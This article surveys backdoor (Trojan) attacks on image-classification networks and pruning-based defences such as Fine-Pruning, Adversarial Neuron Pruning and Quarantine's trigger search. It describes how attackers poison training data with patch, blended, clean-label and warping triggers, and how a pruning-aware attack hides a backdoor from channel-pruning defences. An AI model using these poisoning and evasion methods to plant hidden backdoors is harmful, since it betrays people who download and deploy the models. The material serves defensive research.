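# Finding and removing neural-network backdoors through sparsity, without trusted clean data

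## Backdoors, pruning and what the defender has to work with

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its users expect. Many papers call a backdoor a Trojan. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on examples. A backdoor consists only of particular values of those weights, so there is no separate malicious code to look for.

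Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a backdoored traffic-sign detector that did about as well on ordinary photographs as an honestly trained one. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They were worried about the supply chain, because training is expensive and people pay others to do it or download a finished network. A buyer who tests that network on held-out images won't notice the backdoor, because those images don't contain the trigger. In the paper's experiments with handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honestly trained network's.

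Some defences try to find or remove a backdoor by deleting parts of the network, or by looking for a few unusual weights or channels. They are appealing because they seem to need no trusted data. How far this is true depends on what each method actually uses and on how small a part of the network carries the backdoor.

### A patch on 500 images

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as automobile and frog. In their basic attack, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quarantine*, poisoned 1% of the 50,000 training images, or 500. The attacker stamps a 5-by-5-pixel patch in the upper right corner of each poisoned image and changes its label to one chosen class, the target class, whatever the picture shows.

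Someone then trains a network on all 50,000 images in the ordinary way. The untouched 99% teach it to classify photographs. The only thing in the other 500 that reliably predicts the label is the patch, and the network learns that too. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the stamping as a formula:

x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

Here x is the original image, p is the pattern, and m is a map that is one where the pattern goes and zero elsewhere. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

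Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. ASR depends on whether the count includes images that already belong to the target class. If the target is automobile, classifying a triggered automobile as an automobile is not evidence that the attack worked. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) therefore excludes the target class and counts the other 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Including the 1,000 target-class images would give even an accurate network with no backdoor an ASR of around 10%. Chen and colleagues define ASR over the total number of test samples, so small differences between papers at the low end may come from the counting.

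Zheng and colleagues found that poisoning 1% of the training data with a 3-by-3 patch was enough for an ASR of 100%. The ASR was also 100% at the other two rates they tried, 5% and 10%, and clean accuracy stayed between about 94% and 95% at all three.

A defender can measure only the first of these numbers. Researchers can report an ASR because they planted the trigger, but someone who has downloaded a network doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one.

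### What the attacks look like

The example above is the basic attack, which later papers call BadNets. The attacker puts a small patch or sticker in a fixed place on the poisoned images and gives them wrong labels. In the all-to-one form, the backdoored model assigns every triggered image to the same target class. In the all-to-all form, it assigns each triggered image to the class after its true one, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4.

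Blended attacks mix a faint pattern into an image instead of adding a hard-edged patch. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) mixed such a pattern into face photographs, or used an accessory such as one particular pair of reading glasses as the trigger. They achieved an ASR above 90% with about 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000. That is less than 0.01% of the training set, compared with 1% in the worked example.

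Anyone who checked the 500 stamped images by hand would find frogs labeled "automobile". Clean-label attacks avoid such mismatches. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), every poisoned image looks like a plausible picture of its labeled class, so checking labels against pictures doesn't reveal the attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, ranks such poisons among the most troublesome for that reason. Clean-label attacks are usually weaker, and according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), they need more poisoned images and reach a lower ASR. The gap can be small, though. The clean-label networks of Zheng and colleagues reached an ASR of at least 98.8% on CIFAR-10 and fell behind only on the harder Tiny ImageNet, at about 85%.

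WaNet warps the whole image slightly and smoothly instead of adding a pattern. In an inspection test by Nguyen and Tran (2021), people missed 38.6% of the warped images, compared with 8.7% of those with an added patch.

In the input-aware attack, which the same two researchers had published a few months earlier, each image gets its own small pattern. A pattern made for one image generally doesn't work on another, so there is no universal trigger for a defender to find. Their CIFAR-10 network had an ASR of 99.32% when images carried their own patterns, and it still classified 88.16% of images correctly when they carried patterns made for other images.

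### Masks, channels and repeated pruning

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero. Engineers do it to make networks smaller and reduce the computation needed to run them. Frankle and Carbin (2018) note in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that standard pruning techniques can remove over 90% of the weights without harming accuracy.

The usual bookkeeping device is a mask, a list of zeros and ones as long as the list of weights. If θ stands for the weights and m for the mask, the pruned network has the weights m ⊙ θ. Take five weights, 0.8, −0.02, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.01. Removing the two closest to zero gives the mask 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and a sparsity of 40%, sparsity being the share of weights set to zero. (The m in the stamping formula is also a mask, but over pixels.)

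Papers in this literature use "sparsity" inconsistently. Frankle and Carbin use it for the share of weights that remains, so their 25% means 75% pruned. Chen and colleagues use it both for the share removed, when they describe a regime above 99.97%, and for the share that remains, when they describe a network with "0.05% sparsity".

Image networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, which slide a set of small filters over their input. Each filter produces one output map, or channel. Channel pruning, which papers often call neuron pruning, deletes a whole filter by setting the mask to zero for every weight in that channel. In a layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 by 3 filters, each output channel has 64 × 3 × 3 = 576 of the layer's 36,864 weights, so deleting one channel removes 1.6% of the layer. This is much coarser than deleting single weights, but it is convenient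 because the layer has only 64 candidates to rank.

Iterative magnitude pruning works on single weights and takes its time about it. Frankle and Carbin proceed as follows:

1. Train the network.
2. Delete a fixed share of the surviving weights, those closest to zero.
3. Reset the rest to the values they had before training, keep the mask, and go back to the first step.

Their hypothesis, which was unrelated to security, is that a large, randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that matches the whole network's accuracy when trained alone from its original starting values. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, and they found tickets at 10–20% of the original size or less. When they gave the same subnetworks fresh random starting values, the subnetworks performed much worse, so the mask alone does not explain the result. For larger networks, the third step has to reset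 the weights to values from early in training instead of the original starting values. Chen and colleagues use the values from the third pass over the data.

The customary share is 20% per round, and it is still the typical figure in *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026). After n rounds a fraction 0.8ⁿ of the weights remains:

| Rounds | Weights left | Out of 274,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 274,000 |
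| 10 | 10.7% | about 29,400 |
| 21 | 0.92% | about 2,500 |
| 34 | 0.05% | about 140 |

The last column is based on the size of a small residual network from Frankle and Carbin. Ordinary pruning stops near the second row. The backdoor work goes down to the last row, where fewer than 225 of the network's quarter of a million weights remain.

Each of those rounds is a full training run, so the procedure is slow. It also needs a training set, which someone with only the model's weights doesn't have.

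### What the defender holds

In *TrojAI*, a research programme run by IARPA for the US intelligence community, the defender checks a finished system before anyone deploys it. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) argues that securing the training data instead is impractical because nobody can realistically clean or monitor crowdsourced collections with a billion data points.

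Even so, defenders differ a good deal in what they have. A company that trained its own network on somebody else's data still has that data, poison included. A customer who downloaded the network may have nothing else. The possibilities run roughly like this:

| The defender has | What that allows | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Calculations on the weights themselves | Channel pruning by Zheng and colleagues |
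| Weights and noise inputs | Running the network on random images and searching for a trigger | The trigger search of Chen and colleagues, with 100 noise images |
| Weights and an untrusted training set | Retraining, and so iterative magnitude pruning | The pruning stage of Chen and colleagues |
| Weights and a small trusted clean set | Measuring clean accuracy, retraining safely, finding neurons that clean images never use | The rival methods that Zheng and colleagues tested, with 500 clean images on CIFAR-10 |
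| For an agent: weights and a clean simulator | Generating fresh trigger-free experience | The clean test environments of Karra and colleagues |

The methods in the first three rows all go under names like "data-free" or "no clean data", but they differ widely in the data they use. Zheng and colleagues mean the term literally, since their method computes its scores from the weight matrices and never runs the network on an image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, whose 2020 paper *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* has "data-free cases" in its subtitle, use the term for a search that starts from random images. Chen and colleagues claim to recover the trigger "for free", without clean samples. They use none, but their pruning trains on the full, possibly poisoned training set in every round before the noise images are used. They suggest that suppliers such as the Caffe Model Zoo, a public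 library of trained networks, use their method before release. A supplier might well have the training data, but most people who download its networks won't.

An untrusted set is less useful to the defender than a trusted one, even when it is nearly clean. In the worked example, 500 images drawn at random from the training set would include about five stamped ones. The defender cannot tell which images are stamped or how few there are, and retraining on the sample could teach the network the trigger again. Checking the sample by hand would not help much with clean-label poison.

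The last row of the table covers agents that act in a game or a simulated world. A policy network maps an agent's observations to its actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Clean return, which is measured without triggers, replaces clean accuracy. Since the attacker may poison the environment in which the agent trains, a simulator that the defender knows to be clean is a strong resource, closer to an unlimited supply of trusted images than to a sample of 500.

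### Four places to look for sparsity

Claims that a backdoor is "sparse" can refer to four different things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

A backdoor's sparsity can be measured in weights, by how many must remain after pruning for the backdoor to work. It can also be measured in channels. When Zheng and colleagues fed a backdoored network the same images with and without the trigger, a few channels in some layers changed far more than the rest.

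The defender can also examine activations, the outputs of individual neurons on a given input. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network that fired if and only if the trigger was present, while the other neurons behaved as before. Fine-Pruning, a 2018 defence, uses this observation by deleting neurons that are inactive on clean images. The location of the trigger-specific neurons varied by task. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters devoted to the trigger in the digit networks but none in the traffic-sign networks, perhaps because the stickers there appeared at many sizes and angles.

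The fourth is the trigger's mask, m in the stamping formula. In the worked example, 97.6% of its entries are zero. This sparsity is a property of the image and is unrelated to how the network stores the backdoor, but searches for an unknown trigger rely heavily on it because they look for the smallest change that makes the network assign every image to one class.

WaNet's trigger is a warp that shifts pixels across the whole picture, so there is no small trigger mask, yet Zheng and colleagues cut its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.67% to 0.56% by deleting channels. A backdoor can also occupy few weights without being confined to few channels. The 140 weights that remain after 34 rounds could in principle belong to 140 different channels, and a defender who deleted a few channels would then miss most of them.

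### Does pruning remove a backdoor or preserve it?

Chen and colleagues pruned a backdoored 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 until 0.05% of its weights remained. Its clean accuracy fell to 11.38%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing, but its attack success rate (ASR) was still 94.49%. They call a network in this state a winning Trojan ticket. The result suggests that pruning destroys clean accuracy before it destroys the backdoor.

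Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the pruning method of Zheng and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 98.72% to 2.81% and clean accuracy by 0.67 percentage points. When Nguyen and Tran tried Fine-Pruning on their input-aware attack, clean accuracy was never much higher than the ASR, so the defence could not remove the backdoor without ruining the classifier. Zheng and colleagues' method reduced the ASR of the same attack to 9.88%, so the attack is not immune to all pruning.

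Part of the disagreement may arise because "pruning" refers to different procedures. Chen and colleagues delete the smallest individual weights. Zheng and colleagues delete whole channels, choosing those whose weights make them most sensitive to changes in the input, and Fine-Pruning deletes the channels that clean images don't use. If a backdoor sits in a few large weights, Chen's procedure would leave them in place and Zheng's would delete them, so both results could hold for the same network. Retraining also does a great deal to help a backdoor survive iterative magnitude pruning. When the training set is poisoned, the network is trained on the trigger again in every round, 34 times by the time 0.05% of the weights are left, whereas the channel pruning happens once with no training afterward.

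## Pruning with a small clean dataset: Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Unlike the method of Zheng and colleagues, earlier channel-pruning defences need a small trusted clean set. The defender uses it to decide which channels to delete and when to stop, and in some methods also retrains the network on it. Retraining on clean inputs can remove a backdoor by itself, so a low ASR afterwards doesn't always mean that the pruning worked.

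### Fine-Pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reasoned that a defender could find the trigger-specific neurons of Gu and colleagues without knowing the trigger, because such neurons are quiet on clean inputs. Their defender has paid someone else to train the network but has kept back a validation set that the attacker never sees. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on the clean validation inputs and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
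2. Delete the quietest channel and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Repeat until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune what is left, which means training it a little further on clean inputs.

Pruning goes through roughly three phases. The defender first removes channels that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. The next channels respond only to the trigger, so removing them lowers the ASR while clean accuracy holds. After that, the defender starts to remove channels that clean inputs need.

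Liu and colleagues tried this on three backdoored networks. One recognised 1,283 people from YouTube videos and identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. Another recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern in the recording moved each digit up by one. The third detected traffic signs, and a Post-it note made it choose any wrong category. The attack success rates were:

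| Network | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

For the pruning-alone column, pruning stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. Fine-tuning recovered nearly all of that loss. After the full procedure, clean accuracy was unchanged on faces, 0.2 points lower on speech and 2.4 points higher on traffic signs. The traffic-sign ASR stays fairly high partly because any wrong answer on a triggered sign counts as a successful attack.

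The attack success rate fell only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels. This is poor evidence that the backdoor was confined to a few channels, and better evidence that the clean task needed only a few.

An attacker who expects pruning can get around it, although pruning alone looks nearly good enough on these figures. In Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack, the attacker trains a clean network, deletes the quiet channels, and trains the backdoor into the channels that remain. The attacker then restores the deleted channels, lowering their biases (the constants added to each channel's sum) so that they stay quiet. A defender who starts with the quietest channels prunes the restored ones and leaves the backdoor in place. On the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the ASR dropped. On speech, getting the ASR down to 13% reduced clean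 accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack.

Fine-tuning changes only the weights of neurons that some input activates, so fine-tuning on clean inputs leaves a dormant backdoor neuron unchanged. That is why fine-tuning alone had so little effect on the traffic-sign backdoor. It helps against the pruning-aware attack because that attack moves the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also activate. Against this attack, the full procedure reduced the ASR to 0% on faces and speech and to 36.6% on traffic signs.

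### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, gave the defender 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set. Their method deletes channels anywhere in the network without retraining the remaining weights.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning grew out of an experiment that perturbed networks without pruning them. Each channel's weights were multiplied by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, using a search for the values of δ and ξ between −ε and ε that most degraded the network's predictions on clean images. Under the same limit ε, backdoored networks made more errors than a network trained on clean data, and most of those errors assigned images to the attacker's target class, although no image contained the trigger. Class imbalance did not appear to explain the result in the BadNets case, where poisoning had made the target class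 larger than the others, because a clean network trained on equally imbalanced data was about as robust as the ordinary clean network.

They explain that a backdoor channel is inactive on clean images and that the right change to its weights and bias activates it. Suppose the weights contribute −0.5 on some clean image and the bias is 0.4. The sum is −0.1, and since the network replaces negative sums with zero, the channel is inactive. If ε is 0.4, the search can shrink the weights' contribution to −0.3 and raise the bias to 0.56. The sum is now 0.26, so the channel becomes active, and the later layers respond as they would to the trigger.

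To turn this into a defence, they gave every channel a mask value m between 0 and 1 and solved:

min over m of [ α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

Here w and b are the weights and biases, and L is the loss on the clean images, a number that rises as the network's answers get worse. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate. The second makes it hard to break by perturbation, which pushes down the mask values of sensitive channels. The constant α balances the two terms, and the main experiments use α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4. The algorithm alternates between making δ and ξ more damaging and improving m. After 2,000 rounds it deletes every channel with a mask value below 0.2 and restores the others to full strength. The ResNet-18 in these experiments has 11 million weights but only 4,810 mask values to learn, which is why so few images are enough.

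Across six attacks, the average ASR fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.47 points. The highest remaining ASR was 3.98%, for a clean-label attack. Against a blended attack, the method deleted 233 of the 4,810 channels, or 4.8%.

The number can be much smaller. On a small digit-recognition network, deleting two of the 48 convolutional channels cut the ASR from 99.99% to 0.43%. Deleting 150 of the 512 neurons in the same network's fully connected layer left the ASR at 4.42% and lowered clean accuracy by almost seven points. Wu and Wang suspect that the neurons most closely tied to a simple trigger are in the early layers. If so, Fine-Pruning would miss those neurons, because it prunes only the last convolutional layer.

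The perturbations are essential. When Wu and Wang dropped the second term by setting α to 1, no mask value came close to zero. Deleting more than 5% of the channels in order of mask value still lowered the ASR, but also sharply reduced clean accuracy.

The defender can't check the settings against the real trigger. With ε at 0.4, taking ten steps instead of one to find the worst perturbation raised the blended attack's remaining ASR from 0.46% to 31.34%, while clean accuracy rose from 93.44% to 94.28%. A defender choosing by clean accuracy would therefore have picked the setting with the higher ASR. It's also unclear how well the method would work against the pruning-aware attack, which was not among the six. Wu and Wang assume a dormant backdoor channel in their explanation of the method, but Liu and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can avoid having one.

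### Newer ways to choose the channels

*Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (Li, Yu and Yi, 2024) treats choosing which channels to prune as a search problem. In its method, Optimized Neuron Pruning, a reinforcement-learning agent deletes a few channels at a time. The agent's reward is higher when the trigger stops working and clean images still get the right label. The agent also receives a graph that links channels with similar incoming connections, because backdoor channels tend to connect strongly to other backdoor channels in the previous layer.

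Since the reward requires a trigger, Li and colleagues reconstruct one from 500 clean images with Neural Cleanse, an older trigger-inversion method. On CIFAR-10, without fine-tuning, the average ASR over six attacks fell from 99.57% to 1.26%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. With the real trigger, the ASR fell to 0.58%, so reconstruction errors account for some of the remaining 1.26%.

In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) learn a mask and its inverse. The mask deletes backdoor channels and keeps the ones that clean classification relies on, and the inverse does the opposite. Channels that both tasks need stay in both masked networks. Since the trigger is unknown, they search instead for changes to clean images that fool the original network and the inverse-masked network in the same way. They then adjust the mask until those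 changes no longer fool the masked network.

This method also does no fine-tuning, and it can run on very little data. With two clean images per class, its median ASR across the tests was 5.6%, compared with 51.4% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning. However, it reduced clean accuracy by a median of 17.3%, while the median reduction for Adversarial Neuron Pruning was zero. With 100 images per class, the new method's ASR was 4.2% and its reduction in clean accuracy was 6.5%.

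Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, try to estimate what the trigger does inside the network. A trigger-activated change is the difference in a neuron's output between the same image with and without the trigger. The defender can't measure it directly. For each class k, they instead compute the smallest single shift s in the outputs of the last hidden layer that would push every clean image into that class:

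minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (s + x̂_i) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean image i

Here x̂_i is the layer's output for image i, and w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for the two classes. The attacker's target class stands out because its shift is unusually small. The defender then fine-tunes the network, without deleting any of it, to give clean images their correct labels even after the shift. With 5% of the training set as clean data, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 99.71% to 2.43%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.73% to 92.24%.

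### Pruning or retraining?

The Fine-Pruning experiments differ on whether pruning or fine-tuning removes the backdoor. On faces, either step was enough, so the 0% ASR after the full procedure can't be credited to pruning. On speech and traffic signs, pruning alone did much better than fine-tuning alone. Against the pruning-aware attack, pruning alone failed, while fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR to 0% on faces, 52% on speech and 41.9% on traffic signs.

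Wu and Wang's comparison is a more direct test because one of its methods involves no retraining. The table averages their results over the six attacks. Each cell gives the remaining ASR, with the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points in brackets. The fine-tuning figures use the higher of the two learning rates they tried.

| Clean images | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-Pruning |
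|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.9% (0.5) | 1.7% (8.7) | 2.2% (7.2) |
| 500 | 1.2% (1.5) | 3.0% (7.0) | 21.3% (2.0) |
| 50 | 2.1% (6.5) | 24.2% (14.5) | 34.2% (3.6) |

The objection is sound with 5,000 clean images. Fine-tuning alone and Fine-Pruning give almost the same results there, so Fine-Pruning's low ASR is no evidence that deleting quiet channels helped. With 50 images, fine-tuning alone left the blended attack's ASR at 99.99%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced it to 5.7% without retraining, so deleting channels can be enough. Extra clean images mostly help Adversarial Neuron Pruning preserve clean accuracy, since its ASR is low in all three rows.

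Fine-tuning can even undo the effect of pruning. As an ablation, Iwahana and colleagues used their estimated shift to choose channels to delete, and measured the ASR before and after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. For the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, pruning lowered the ASR from 100% to 37.74%, and fine-tuning raised it back to 100%. On a German traffic-sign dataset, it rose from 0.30% after pruning to 98.81% after fine-tuning. For other attacks, fine-tuning lowered the ASR. For example, it fell from 87.60% to 26.02% on CIFAR-10 for Lira, an attack that learns an almost invisible trigger. In the BadNets case, pruning may have damaged features that the backdoor shares with clean classification, and fine-tuning may have repaired them for both.

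Adversarial Neuron Pruning still needs clean images even though it avoids retraining. It computes every mask update on them and relies on their labels being correct. If a few of the 500 images carried the trigger and the attacker's label, the first term of the objective would favour keeping the backdoor channels, because deleting them would make those images count as errors.

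## Quarantine: finding the trigger in an extremely pruned network

Unlike Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the *Quarantine* method of Chen and colleagues needs no trusted clean images, only the possibly poisoned training set. It tries to identify the attacker's target class and the trigger, not to repair the suspect network. To do this, it uses pruning to get a network so small that little besides the backdoor is left.

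The procedure is as follows:

1. Run iterative magnitude pruning on the training set, deleting 20% of the remaining weights per round, and save the pruned network from every round.
2. Copy each pruned network and train the copy for ten more steps on the same data.
3. Compute a number called the Trojan score from the pruned network and its copy.
4. Pick the round with the highest score.
5. In that round's network, search for the smallest patch that moves 100 images of random noise into a given class. Repeat this for every class and see which one needs the smallest patch.

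The last step is an older technique. The first four choose the network to run it on.

### Down to 140 weights

Chen and colleagues call the networks they examine Trojan tickets, and they skip the usual reset of the weights for them. A ticket therefore keeps the weights from the end of a full training run, minus the fifth that the latest cut removed, and it has not been trained since to make up for the loss. The copy in step 2 gets a little training. If each training step uses one batch of 128 images, ten steps cover 1,280 images, about 13 of which carry the trigger.

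On CIFAR-10, with a coloured patch as the trigger, pruning up to 90% of a 20-layer network left clean accuracy and ASR close to those of the unpruned network. The amount of pruning engineers use to shrink a network therefore neither removed nor exposed this backdoor. Above 99% sparsity, clean accuracy and ASR diverged. Round 34 produced the winning Trojan ticket, which kept about 140 weights (0.05%) and had an ASR of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%. With a grey patch, the peak came above 99.97% sparsity, which takes at least 37 rounds and leaves around 70 weights.

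Chen and colleagues plot which filters still contain a weight but give no count, so the number of channels those weights belong to is unclear.

Ten steps of fine-tuning lowered the ASR of the winning ticket. The ticket and its fine-tuned copy have the same mask and differ only in the values of the remaining weights, so the change in those values must have lowered the ASR. It therefore doesn't follow that the backdoor is mostly encoded in the mask, meaning in which weights remain, as Quarantine concludes.

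### The Trojan score

A researcher can find the winning ticket by plotting ASR against sparsity, but a defender can't measure ASR. Chen and colleagues therefore used a substitute from work on training stability, which a defender can compute from the training set alone.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, giving each copy the images in a different random order and with different random alterations. They then mixed the trained networks weight by weight, for example 70% of one and 30% of the other, and measured the mixture's error at 30 evenly spaced proportions. The error barrier is the highest of these errors minus the average error of the two trained networks. The networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero, and in practice the researchers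 treated anything under 2% as no barrier.

For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, copies made before any training had a large barrier between them, and mixtures of them did no better than guessing. Copies made after 2,000 iterations, 3% of the way through training, had essentially no barrier. Frankle and colleagues also found that heavily pruned networks trained to full accuracy only when they were stable in this sense. The measure is still in use, and *Model Merging* (2026) defines it with the training objective's loss instead of the error.

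Chen and colleagues apply the same calculation to a pruned network φ₁ and its fine-tuned copy φ₂:

Trojan score = max over α from 0 to 1 of E(α φ₁ + (1 − α) φ₂) − [E(φ₁) + E(φ₂)] / 2

E is the error on the training set, including the poisoned images. Suppose the pruned network gets 89% of the training images wrong, the copy gets 75% wrong, and the worst mixture gets 92% wrong. The average of the first two is 82%, so the score is 10 percentage points.

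Chen and colleagues argue that without an attack, the three errors would be about equal and the score would be about zero. They cite Frankle and colleagues for this, but those experiments compared two networks that had both finished training. Here one network has just lost a fifth of its weights and the other has had ten steps to recover. Their errors could easily differ with no backdoor involved, and any difference raises the score. The line between the networks includes its own endpoints, so the highest error on it can't be lower than the larger of the two. It follows that:

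Trojan score ≥ |E(φ₁) − E(φ₂)| / 2

In the example, this accounts for 7 of the 10 points. A high score may mean only that ten steps of training changed the error a lot. That error is also measured mostly on clean images, since they make up 99% of the training set in the basic attack.

The sparsities also differ. The pruned 20-layer networks of Frankle and colleagues had between 8.6% and 16.8% of their weights left, at least 170 times the share in the winning Trojan ticket. Their results don't imply that a clean network with 0.05% of its weights left would score near zero.

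Chen and colleagues partly explain why the score peaks where it does. They plotted the training loss around the winning tickets and found sharp minima, where a small change in the weights changes the loss a lot. A few steps of fine-tuning would then be enough to produce a high score. This explanation doesn't show that the trigger causes the peak.

The score does pick the right round fairly often, though. The experiments covered 1 to 100 steps of fine-tuning, with ten repeats for each number, and seven or more steps were judged enough for the coloured patch. For the clean-label attack, the score failed to locate the winning ticket in 3 of 10 repeats.

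The search can fail if it uses a network from the wrong pruning round. In a less pruned network that still had high clean accuracy and a high ASR, a search for the coloured patch identified the wrong class, and the pattern it found worked on only 8.6% of test images. In a pruned network where both numbers were low, the search again identified the wrong class. The unpruned network gave a better result than the first of these because the search found the right class, so pruning doesn't always make the trigger easier to find.

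### Searching for the trigger

The search in step 5 is called trigger inversion. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, set out the idea behind it, which is that a backdoor acts as a shortcut into the attacker's class. Turning every image into an "automobile" takes a great many pixel changes in a network without a backdoor, but only 25 if a 5-by-5 patch triggers a backdoor to that class. The smallest change that moves all images into the attacker's class can therefore be no bigger than the trigger, and for the other classes it should be much bigger.

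For a candidate class t, Chen and colleagues solve:

min over z, δ of E_x[ ℓ( (1 − z) ⊙ x + z ⊙ δ ; φ, t ) ] + γ h(z, δ)

This is the stamping formula from the CIFAR-10 example with the trigger as the unknown. δ is the pattern and z is the mask that determines where it goes. E_x is an average over the base images x, here 100 images whose pixel values are drawn from a standard normal distribution. φ is the winning Trojan ticket. The loss ℓ is small when φ assigns the stamped image to class t, and h is a penalty, weighted by γ, that keeps the trigger compact. A mask of zeros and ones would be hard to optimise, so the method lets its entries take any value between 0 and 1.

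The penalty comes from *TABOR* (2019), which tested a search without one on two traffic-sign classifiers, one clean and one backdoored. The search often returned patterns that were scattered across the image or much too large, and some covered the sign itself. *TABOR* therefore penalises both the mask's size and its roughness, which is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring mask entries. A 5-by-5 block in the corner of an image and 25 isolated pixels both have a size of 25. The block gets a smaller penalty because its roughness is 10, since only two of its sides border empty pixels, while the isolated pixels have a roughness of 100.

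A penalty of this kind also relies on a guess about the attacker, because it favours small solid patches. Most of Chen and colleagues' tests used such patches as triggers.

Once the search has run for every class, the defender compares the sizes of the recovered triggers. The size is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Some class will always have the smallest one, in a clean network too, so the defender also needs a rule for when the smallest is suspiciously small. The rule in Neural Cleanse is:

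anomaly index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median is that of the norms across all classes, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the norms from it. If the norms are normally distributed, the constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. A class counts as infected if its norm is below the median and its index is above 2.

Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. The rule was less precise about which classes were infected. In a backdoored network that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the attacker's class and 23 uninfected ones. These experiments ran the search on correctly labelled clean images. Chen and colleagues replace those images with noise and the full network with the pruned one.

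### How well the recovered triggers work

The next table gives the ASR of the recovered trigger when the search ran on noise images, first in the unpruned network and then in the winning Trojan ticket. "Wrong class" means the smallest trigger belonged to a class other than the attacker's. GTSRB is a German traffic-sign dataset, and Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class version of a large photograph collection.

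| Network and data | Trigger | Unpruned network | Winning Trojan ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | Grey patch | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | Coloured patch | 48.0% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | Coloured patch, bottom left | 10.5%, wrong class | 86.7% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | Clean-label | 9.6% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | WaNet, altered | 40.1% | 96.7% |
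| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Coloured patch | 33.6% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Coloured patch | 13.0%, wrong class | 81.8% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | Coloured patch | 13.7% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-100 | Coloured patch | 13.8% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-20s, digits (MNIST) | Coloured patch | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20s, GTSRB | Coloured patch | 54.0% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-20s, YouTube faces | Coloured patch | 6.2%, wrong class | 67.0% |
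| ResNet-18, Restricted ImageNet | Coloured patch | 9.8%, wrong class | 98.7% |

The search identified the attacker's class in all 13 settings when run on the winning ticket, and in 9 when run on the unpruned network. The YouTube result is the most impressive, because a random guess among 1,283 classes would almost certainly be wrong.

Noise images worked nearly as well as real ones in the pruned network. Replacing the noise with 100 clean images raised the coloured patch's recovered ASR from 99.6% to 99.8%. In the unpruned network, the same change raised it from 48.0% to 72.6%, and using ten clean images raised it to 77.2%. A defender with ten clean images can therefore get a good part of the improvement without pruning, at least for this trigger.

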